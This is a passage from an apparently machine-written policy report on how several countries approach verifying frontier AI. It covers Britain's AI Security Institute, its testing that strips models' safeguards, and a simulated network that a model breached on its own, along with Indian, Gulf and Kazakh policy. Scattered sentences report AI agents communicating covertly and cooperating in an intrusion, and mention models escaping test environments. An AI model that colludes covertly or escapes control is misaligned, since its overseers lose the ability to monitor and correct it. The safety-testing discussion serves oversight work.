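Member governments disagree more than the Commission's statements imply. In November 2023, when negotiations on the AI Act were nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the models that underlie other AI products. France and Germany had promising developers to protect, and their position is consistent with fearing foreign domination more than AI. In June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council of EU governments, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to postpone parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. *EU Commission ready to listen to countries' concerns about AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributed the growing support for a pause to late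 technical standards and American pressure.

The governments and Parliament eventually delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as the screening of job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change the powers over general-purpose models. Germany's position has changed the most since 2023. Chancellor Merz signed the September call, and his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants an international body modelled on the IAEA.

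Only eight of the 27 member states had a leader among the first signatories, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission alone. She can have OpenAI fined without national governments' permission, but she could not promise foreign inspectors access to a French or Polish defence ministry's data centre, because the AI Act leaves national security to the member states. Its military exemption covers their programmes as well as the Pentagon's.

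## The United Kingdom, which tests models by permission

British officials often test new American models before they go on sale, which is earlier than the European Commission can demand anything. But the AI Security Institute, a government research body, has no legal power to make developers hand over their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to withhold this voluntary access.

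### From Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

The institute dates from the first AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the summit's declaration, signatories including the United States and China warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak's government gave the new AI Safety Institute a remit that ranged from biased systems to "humanity losing control of AI completely", according to *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025).

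Keir Starmer's Labour government changed the emphasis. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI that about 60 states, including China, approved at a summit in Paris. That same week the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, hacking and crime, and would no longer deal with bias or free speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but he described the danger as people who would use AI against Britain and its allies. The priorities that Jackson lists do not include loss of control of AI, which can happen without a hostile user.

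The government denied that its refusal to sign was meant to please Washington. Unnamed officials suggested otherwise in a press report that survives in Spanish as Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*. Some hoped that agreeing with the Americans about AI would keep Britain out of Donald Trump's trade war. This evidence is second-hand, though it fits the timing.

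By the end of 2026 loss of control was again the government's main worry. Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the world was at a "tipping point", because AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He was drawing on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which the institute's directors warned him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Days earlier, attackers had crippled the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools.

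Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's year as chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its requirements: people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and the technology must be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham is asking for verification of companies, and did not propose that states inspect each other.

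### How the institute works

Major developers have signed voluntary agreements to give the institute models before release. Its testers assess how dangerous a model could be by using a version without the safeguards that normally make it refuse to help an attacker. They also test the safeguards by trying to get round them, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June. A model can do alarmingly well on the first kind of test and still be fairly safe to sell if its safeguards hold.

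Britain spends a lot on this work by the standards of the field. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The government's latest Budget added £500 million, to be shared between testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with recruiting good engineers for less than industry pays. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

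The institute publishes some of its test results, a regular report on trends in frontier AI, and software that other evaluators use. It has also published research in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people.

The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This kind of testing is the closest AI has to Sweden's seismic station, although a Chinese developer can still keep its best model closed.

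### Five months to build, five hours to solve

On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results of a test called Zero Energy. The institute's staff had spent five months building and securing a simulated computer network for a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack on this network the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra worked without human help and took 5 hours and 18 minutes. It used about $50 worth of AI tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

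The testers had expected Zero Energy to last for months. They watched the models do original security research on their own, which they had not seen a model do before. For that reason the institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

The models might do less damage in practice than in this test, because the simulated company had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the version on sale has stricter protections. A well-defended network might have stopped the attack, but Zero Energy was not designed to test this. Still, at $50 an attempt, someone with an unguarded copy of such a model could attack a thousand networks for $50,000, so even a low success rate would matter. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British business networks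 might now be at risk, and that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

Zero Energy shows that a middle power's technical body can learn something important about a foreign company's product from an experiment it designed itself. British officials told the prime minister what they had found before they told the public. But GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks when the results appeared, and the institute had no power to delay its release.

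### What the institute cannot see

Suppose that a laboratory finishes training a model in January and starts using it to help design the next one, but does not give the institute a copy until May. The institute could then do an excellent evaluation and still miss four months of the work that most worries Burnham.

De Zoete and Burnikell raised this problem in their letter. Companies increasingly use their most powerful models in-house for months before release and may never release some of them, according to a summary by the Russian business site Inc. Russia. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it follows its own rules. So far, the institute has responded by drafting voluntary standards for monitoring models and making automated research more transparent.

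The directors' letter itself relied heavily on the companies' figures to show how far AI had taken over AI research. Anthropic had rated its own Claude models as doing most of the work in 26 per cent of its research tasks. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now oversees nearly six eight-hour days' worth of agent work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that much of the data came from developers' internal assessments and that they did not know when, or by how much, progress would speed up.

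The institute also cannot count chips, because that would require access to data centres, and most of the relevant ones are in the United States and China. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will impose new rules on data centres in Britain, but these concern protection against attack.

The institute only partly meets the definition of verification, because it controls the test but the company being tested decides whether the test happens. The European Commission can demand access to models but has few people to use it. The two could help each other if the developers allowed the institute to share its findings with the Commission.

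### The White House asks the companies to wait

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, and added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

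Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted time to secure American systems first, and added that "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

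The American reasoning had some merit. A version of Mythos without safeguards is a hacking tool, and even an allied government would gain an advantage by receiving it a week before everyone else.

The reach of the request is less clear. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents it as an order that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Politico's sources described a request, and Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond that model. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which relays Politico at length, describes the companies as having to choose between shutting out the institute and annoying the White House.

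That choice matters more than the exact scope of the request. Washington needed a formal order to cut foreigners off in June, but in September, if Politico was right, it only had to ask, and Anthropic appears to have complied.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. By Butcher's account, the restored access covered Google DeepMind and the other two developers. If so, British officials had needed American consent to test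 models from a company headquartered in London.

Britain had regained its access but had not gained a right to it. When reporters asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He added that he was very confident about the current generation of models.

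### The law that Britain has not passed

Parliament could make independent testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, so that testing would no longer depend entirely on permission. A House of Commons committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October to discuss this and other ideas. Kyle had promised an AI bill soon after Labour took power in 2024, and it was meant to give the institute more independence from ministers. Narayan now says he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

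His reason, he told an audience at the Labour conference, was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but probably not a criminal charge. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

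Even if Narayan were right about the law, the ban would only stop an activity that he says Britain cannot carry out anyway, and it would not affect a laboratory in California. A testing law would do somewhat more, though it would have the same gaps as the EU's and a much smaller market behind it.

### Did Britain sign the September call?

Britain had not signed the September call by the end of November, as far as the public record shows. Its own documents support this. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October, their joint text mentioned Mark Carney's signature but, for Britain, only Burnham's G20 plans, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. On 12 November Narayan met his Norwegian counterpart, Torgeir Micaelsen, and the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to "UK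 and Norwegian initiatives" that might reinforce each other. Britain was also not among the six governments behind the Paris Call that month.

Ministers mostly talked about their own plan. In New York, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could produce a single set of global principles and standards, with the institute in a leading role. He spoke of a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more guardrails, and said he wanted to assure Trump of this, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. He did not explain in these remarks why he could not also sign.

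**Alliance with Washington.** The call came out the day before Burnham's first meeting with Trump, and in his UN speech he described Britain as America's closest ally, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Britain had also sided with the United States in Paris in 2025. But eleven other NATO members signed the call, so being allied with Washington did not prevent signing. Burnham also disagreed with Trump in public, promoting global standards when Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

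**Protecting the institute's access.** Few of the signatories had as much privileged access to lose as Britain. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, said this access was partly why the government would want to stay aligned with Washington, although he saw no reason not to sign. Officials already knew from Mythos 5.1 how fragile the access was. Even a small fear of losing it would have been enough to deter Britain from signing, because one more signature was worth so little. If early access is worth 10 to Britain and signing is worth 0.3, a 5 per cent chance of losing access is an expected loss of 0.5, which is more than Britain would gain by signing. These figures are invented, but the real ones would probably lead to the same conclusion.

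Britain stayed off the list and Politico reported the American request in the same week, which is awkward for this explanation. But that shows only that caution did not work in September. Caution may still have made Narayan's lobbying easier in October.

**Doubt about a new body.** Burnham's plan relies on the G20, which includes the United States and China, and on standards that his own institute would write. An international institution with its own evaluators could rival that institute. However, ministers do not appear to have criticised the proposed institution, and the call was loose enough for a sceptical government to sign. Doubt about a new body also does not explain Britain's absence from the Paris Call, which did not propose one.

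The United Kingdom probably stayed out in September mainly to protect its institute's access to models, and the alliance mattered largely because that access depends on it. By late November the institute had regained access and Burnham sounded at least as alarmed as the signatories, so a wish to lead the process himself probably explains more of the country's continued absence.

The government seems to fear runaway AI, since it pays for the work and has kept paying through a change of prime minister. Unusually, it also wants early access to models mainly to test them. That makes it a cautious advocate of verification. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and Britain and Canada plan staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. But the institute cannot share OpenAI's models with its partners, and a British demand for compulsory inspection would risk the voluntary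 testing Britain already has.

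## India, with Kenya and South Africa as comparisons

India did not sign the September call either, though probably for different reasons than Britain. Its ministers discuss AI mainly as a means of development, and for decades Indian governments have refused nuclear treaties that gave some members lighter duties than others.

### Fortune and fear at the Delhi summit

In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the series began by discussing existential risk and had broadened to how AI affects people's lives. Prime Minister Narendra Modi welcomed the change. In his speech, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (PMIndia, 2026), he divided the world into people who see fear in AI and people who see fortune, and he placed India in the second group.

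Modi also criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" and develop it in secret. He wanted developers to share their code, so that millions of young people could make it safer. Indian companies could use open models, and Indian engineers could examine them without asking anyone. However, a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing it, which would worry a government that put safety first. Modi asked for AI to be "lawful and verifiable", but the checks he described were labels that tell people whether a picture or video is real, and he did not mention inspecting laboratories.

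The official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89 endorsers, including the United States, China and Russia. They took note of a voluntary charter on wider access to AI resources and a voluntary shared library of testing tools. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" but did not mention verification. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (2026) criticises the summit for producing well-meant but non-binding declarations.

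The United States would not have supported a stronger text. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States signed a separate AI declaration with India that day.

### What the guidelines committee thought about losing control

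India's domestic policy follows the same order of priorities. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a government committee, recommend that existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law yet. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which puts responsible innovation before caution when other things are equal.

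The committee did list loss of control among six categories of risk. It proposed human approval for critical decisions, audit trails and, where machines act too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers like those in financial trading. These would help with a faulty system in an Indian bank but do little about a model that escaped from a laboratory in California.

The committee also warned that advanced systems might invent covert ways to communicate and then cooperate in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". Eight months later, OpenAI's agents cooperated in much this way during the Hugging Face intrusion. Indian officials had therefore heard of the danger that alarmed the September signatories, but had ranked other matters above it.

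The Indian government has invested in domestic AI capacity. By August 2025 it was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 specialised chips at subsidised prices and building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer ones for strategic uses. It had also chosen four start-ups to develop sovereign models and would cover up to a quarter of their computing costs. The effort is small compared with a single planned European gigafactory, but it gives India its own developers to protect.

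India is not unusual in putting capacity first. The organisers of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. South Centre, an intergovernmental research body for developing countries, describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

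### How a safety rule could freeze the gap

Indian diplomats accept that AI carries risks, but they object to letting the risks dominate. In *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025), a senior foreign ministry official asked the Security Council not to stigmatise technologies and said that access for development "must not be restricted". In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (Parvathaneni, 2026), from June 2026, India's ambassador to the UN wanted the UN's new scientific panel on AI to give equal attention to how developing countries could benefit, and to avoid prescribing policy.

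These remarks reflect a worry that the leaders in AI might write safety rules that keep everyone else behind. Whether a rule would do so depends on details that have little to do with safety.

Suppose the leaders' largest training runs have used 10^27 operations and India's largest has used 10^24. If a new treaty banned any further run above 10^25, India could increase the size of its runs only tenfold, while the leaders kept models trained with a hundred times India's legal maximum. If the limit were 10^27, the leaders could not do larger runs than they already had, and India could in principle catch up. Inspectors could check either limit with the same methods, but India would have good reason to oppose the lower one, even if it could accept the higher one. A government that mainly feared runaway AI might well prefer the lower limit, because it would allow fewer dangerous models to be built.

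A treaty could also require outside tests of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, without banning anything. At first this would apply almost entirely to the leading developers, and Indian developers would be covered only after they had grown tenfold. The September call is closest to this kind of treaty. It also includes a promise not to widen the gap in access, so a fear of locking in inequality doesn't explain very well why India didn't join.

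### The unequal treaties

The fear has a precedent in India's nuclear history. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and India helped write the eight-nation memorandum of 1962. But it rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal duties. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cut-off date, so it could have joined only by giving up the option of a bomb.

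The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty applied the same ban to all its members, yet India called it unequal too. The nuclear powers had already tested their weapons, could go on improving them with computer simulations, and would not commit to a date for disarming. India blocked agreement on the text in Geneva in 1996. Its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, then told the General Assembly that India would never sign "this unequal treaty", and India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

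*India’s Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, the Permanent Mission of India's document for the 2026 session of the General Assembly, still commits the country to "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable nuclear disarmament" and maintains its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

India has accepted inspectors on other terms. The same paper strongly supports the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires every member to destroy its stocks and makes no exception for great powers. India joined at the start, declared a stockpile and had destroyed it under international inspection by 2009. India also agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection, and in return the countries that export nuclear technology lifted their restrictions on civil nuclear trade with it in 2008. The remaining reactors and the weapons programme stayed closed to inspectors.

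### Do Indian officials make the comparison?

Indian officials have rarely connected these treaties with AI themselves. Modi mentioned nuclear power at the Delhi summit, but only as an example of a technology that can destroy or help. The priorities paper treats AI as a development issue and nuclear weapons as a disarmament issue, without linking the two. George came closer when he told the Security Council that states should settle arms control questions in inclusive and transparent forums, though he was speaking about military AI and named no treaty.

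India abstained on General Assembly resolution 80/23, which concerns human control over nuclear weapons as AI spreads. One commentary, South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, attributes the abstention to India's position outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its dislike of rules that risk "codifying asymmetric obligations". That is plausible, but India's status outside the treaty matters directly to a vote on nuclear weapons, so the abstention is weaker evidence of how India would vote on inspecting data centres.

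India also objects for reasons other than a fear of discrimination. In November 2025 it voted for a resolution on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs. The Permanent Mission of India's *India’s Explanations of Vote* (2025) says India abstained because it does not accept duties under human rights law in armed conflict.

The nuclear comparison is therefore an outsider's interpretation of Indian policy. It fits reasonably well, but it is not New Delhi's stated position on AI.

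### Outside the September call

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was in New York when the call came out. He told a meeting of Global South countries, which he chaired, that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026) reported his appeal for a larger role for the Global South alongside the leaders' demand for oversight. On 26 September he told the General Assembly that every nation had a right to develop its own models in line with its own priorities. According to NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*, the dangers of AI he mentioned were bias and a loss of mutual respect. He did not discuss the control of frontier models, which was the subject of the call.

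One possible reason for India's absence is its relationship with Washington. India belongs to the American-led Pax Silica initiative and has stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up. But membership did not stop Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, which all joined Pax Silica in June, from signing the call in September. India might still have had more to lose by signing, because it was courting American investment and had signed its own AI declaration with Washington.

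A second reason is that two Nordic governments wrote the call and invited others to sign it, whereas India wants states to negotiate such matters at the UN. The priorities paper calls for the "primacy of Member States" in AI governance. India was willing to endorse a text on AI when it was the host and had shaped the wording. It regards itself as a leading voice of the Global South and gains little from being the twenty-first country to sign someone else's statement.

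The third explanation is indifference. If the government regards runaway AI as a remote problem, it had no strong reason to act within a few days. Judging by its own guidelines, this is at least as likely as the other two.

### The argument against a duopoly

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion column in an Indian newspaper, argues for taking more interest. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on what they now call "super intelligence", alongside their emergency line for AI incidents. The columnist compares the line with the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but nobody has agreed on what counts as an AI incident, so neither government knows when it should call.

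The columnist fears that the United States and China will agree on the definitions between themselves and present them to everyone else. The columnist therefore argues that India should help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" now, while it still has leverage. India has leverage because the two rivals both want its market and cannot easily collude against it.

For the national incident database that the guidelines committee proposed, Indian officials have already borrowed a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system leads to a specific harm, such as injury or damage to property. If an American model corrupted patient records in a hospital in Chennai, the event would count. Washington and Beijing might not count it, since they set up their line to avoid misunderstandings with each other.

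The OECD's wording also leaves out near misses, because it requires actual harm. A model that escaped its test environment and was caught before it did any damage would not count as an incident. For anyone worried about loss of control, reports of such near misses are the most useful. An Indian negotiator who cared about safety would try to add them, while one who cared mainly about development might resist a wider definition that could one day apply to Indian start-ups.

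Thresholds raise the same conflict. A threshold based on what a model can do would apply to the leaders first, while one based on the number of chips in a building could apply to an Indian data centre used only to answer farmers' questions in Marathi.

The weakest part of the column is its confidence in India's leverage. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit*, a report from an Indian think tank, similarly argues that India can demand responsible behaviour from the leaders because it supplies so many of their customers and so much of their talent and data. Companies do care about this, but governments may not. India was reportedly among the countries promised Anthropic's Mythos, yet the June order still applied to it. Rivalry can also work against inspection, because Washington or Beijing could offer India cheap chips and models to keep it quiet about what happens in their laboratories.

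### Kenya and South Africa signed

Wanting AI for development evidently does not prevent a government from also asking for verification. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa both signed the September call, and their governments also treat AI as a development question. South Africa devoted a task force to AI and sustainable development when it chaired the G20 in 2025, and Kenya endorsed the Delhi declaration. South Africa is missing from the official list of 89 endorsers, but Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91, so it may have joined later.

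The three countries have different nuclear histories. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors then checked its account, which helped to restore its standing as apartheid ended, so South African officials have reason to think their country benefited from accepting an unequal inspection regime. Kenya has been a member of the treaty for decades. India stayed out, kept its weapons and eventually obtained much of the civil nuclear trade that the treaty was supposed to reserve for members, which gives Indian officials reason to think that refusing such a regime was the right choice.

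India also has more to inspect. A promise to admit inspectors would require little of Kenya or South Africa at present, since neither has a developer close to any likely threshold. India's sovereign models are also far from the frontier, but the government hopes they will get closer.

Relations with Washington distinguish the three countries less clearly. Trump had boycotted South Africa's G20 summit, so Ramaphosa had little American goodwill to lose. Ruto had some to lose, because the United States had named Kenya a major non-NATO ally in 2024, but he still signed.

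Kenya's record is slightly better evidence of an interest in safety than its signature. Kenya, unlike India, was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is also among the countries drafting the more demanding rules for AI providers. Kenya may be concerned about dangerous models, but it is equally possible that, as a smaller state, it uses shared institutions to get expertise it could not afford alone. Either motive would lead it to support the proposed UN body, and three countries are too few to show which difference between them matters most.

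### Verification on Indian terms

Incident reporting is the easiest kind of verification for India to accept. The guidelines committee already wanted organisations to report harm confidentially and without fear of penalties. An international version would give Indian officials information about foreign models and require little of Indian companies, but it would still need some independent check to count as verification.

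India could probably also support an international body that tests models, if its scientists reported findings and left the decisions to governments. Parvathaneni asked for this division of labour in the UN panel, and the nuclear test-ban network in Vienna works similarly. India would find testing more attractive if it came with training for its own AI Safety Institute.

Whether India would accept inspectors in its own data centres is a harder question. The chemical weapons case suggests that it would if American and Chinese sites were open on the same terms. The 2008 reactor agreement suggests that India might open its civilian data centres in return for guaranteed chips or models. Its military systems would almost certainly stay closed. George told the Security Council that India had its own framework for evaluating AI in defence, and he did not invite outsiders to use it. If the United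 States and China claimed the same exemption, the regime would not cover military AI, just as the EU's AI Act does not.

India would have strong reasons to reject a limit that let the leading countries keep what they had already built, or a regime in which only the American and Chinese governments saw the evidence. Restricting chips to a few owners to make inspection easier would conflict directly with Jaishankar's claim that each nation has a right to its own models.

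Demanding equal terms can also be a convenient way to refuse. India has called for universal nuclear disarmament for decades, knowing that the nuclear powers will not agree, and has built up its own arsenal in the meantime. It did comply when the great powers accepted equal rules on chemical weapons, but those weapons mattered much less to its security. If Indian leaders come to see AI as they see nuclear weapons, an equal treaty might not be enough to persuade them to join.

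## The Gulf states and Kazakhstan, members of rival initiatives

India insists on equal terms, but the largest AI companies in the Gulf have accepted one-sided American checks because they need American chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain nevertheless signed the September call. So did Kazakhstan, which had joined an American AI initiative in June and the Chinese alternative in July.

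### From oil to computing

Gulf governments have spent decades trying to replace oil revenue. AI suits them because it needs money, land and energy, which they have, and because their rulers can approve power stations quickly. The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

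That same month, during a visit by Donald Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the president's brother and national security adviser, is building it with American partners. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Humain has talked of building about 6 gigawatts by 2034 and began with an order for 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Such announcements don't reliably predict what companies will build, particularly eight years ahead.

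The Gulf's capital and speed are more valuable to developers than its cheap energy, which explains less of the plan than it might seem to. A hypothetical $10 billion site with 100,000 chips, drawing 200 megawatts, would use about $88 million of electricity a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Writing off the site over five years would cost $2 billion a year, so free electricity would save the owner about 4 per cent of the combined cost.

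Gulf states also have less control over AI than over oil. They own their oil, but they have to buy a new generation of chips every few years from a company that needs the US government's permission to sell them.

The UAE also cares about its standing. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) describes the country as a "trusted global partner". The UAE's delegation to Washington in June included G42 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that owns shares in OpenAI.

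### What Washington checks

American officials worried for years that China would get chips sold to the Gulf, or access to them. G42 had bought equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese companies. In late 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, alongside security commitments that the two companies had worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

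In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department described only briefly in its announcement. American officials can also visit foreign buyers to check whether exported goods are where the licence requires them to be, a procedure known as an end-use check.

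The need for further licences probably gives the companies more reason to comply than any visit does. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips would draw 70 megawatts. A full 5-gigawatt campus would need about 2.5 million chips, or about seventy approvals of 35,000 chips each. Much of the campus would serve American companies, which also need licences. Under a preliminary deal the press reported in May 2025, G42 would get only a fifth of the 500,000 advanced chips the UAE could import each year.

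In February 2026 G42 proposed using cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits to monitor American chips. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, the system would give continuous, verifiable information on where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 offered it as a model for other countries that buy American chips.

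This resembles the register of chip use that Scher and Thiergart want for a treaty, and a Gulf company, G42, has volunteered to build one. But G42 would run its own monitoring system, so this would count as verification only if American officials could test the records by means the company does not control.

The American conditions were also designed for a different danger from the one in the September call, the leaking of chips to China. An owner could keep every chip in its place, exclude every Chinese customer and still train a model that escaped its control. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations per second, 35,000 of them could reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in 33 days.

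### Two initiatives that don't inspect their leaders

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models, and to reduce reliance on China. Qatar and the UAE were the eighth and ninth to sign its non-binding declaration (Hudson Institute, 2026), and by October 2026 there were 25 signatories. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, though he thinks it is better placed than the alternatives.

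Pax Silica has the beginnings of a monitoring system, but only for goods. Tanner and colleagues describe an American-funded platform that would record the origin of shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speed them through customs. The State Department plans to try it first with Panama's ports. If the platform spreads to other members, Washington will learn more about where their chips go, and the members may learn a little about where one another's go, but they won't learn what American developers are training.

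Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Most are poorer than the members of Pax Silica, and few have close military ties with the United States.

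The official account, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent organisation with the broad aims of promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The account mentions no inspections, model tests or duty to report incidents. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the other 28 founders shared these equally, each would get about 35 places a year, though countries outside WAICO may be eligible too.

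China's main attraction is its open-weight models, which protect the countries that use them from a sudden withdrawal like the one in June. That protection may not extend to newer models, because Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to Martina's Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

Both governments offer their partners technology, and neither has offered to open its own programme to them. Joining either group may therefore give a state access to technology, but a state concerned about safety would have to look elsewhere.

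### The draft letter

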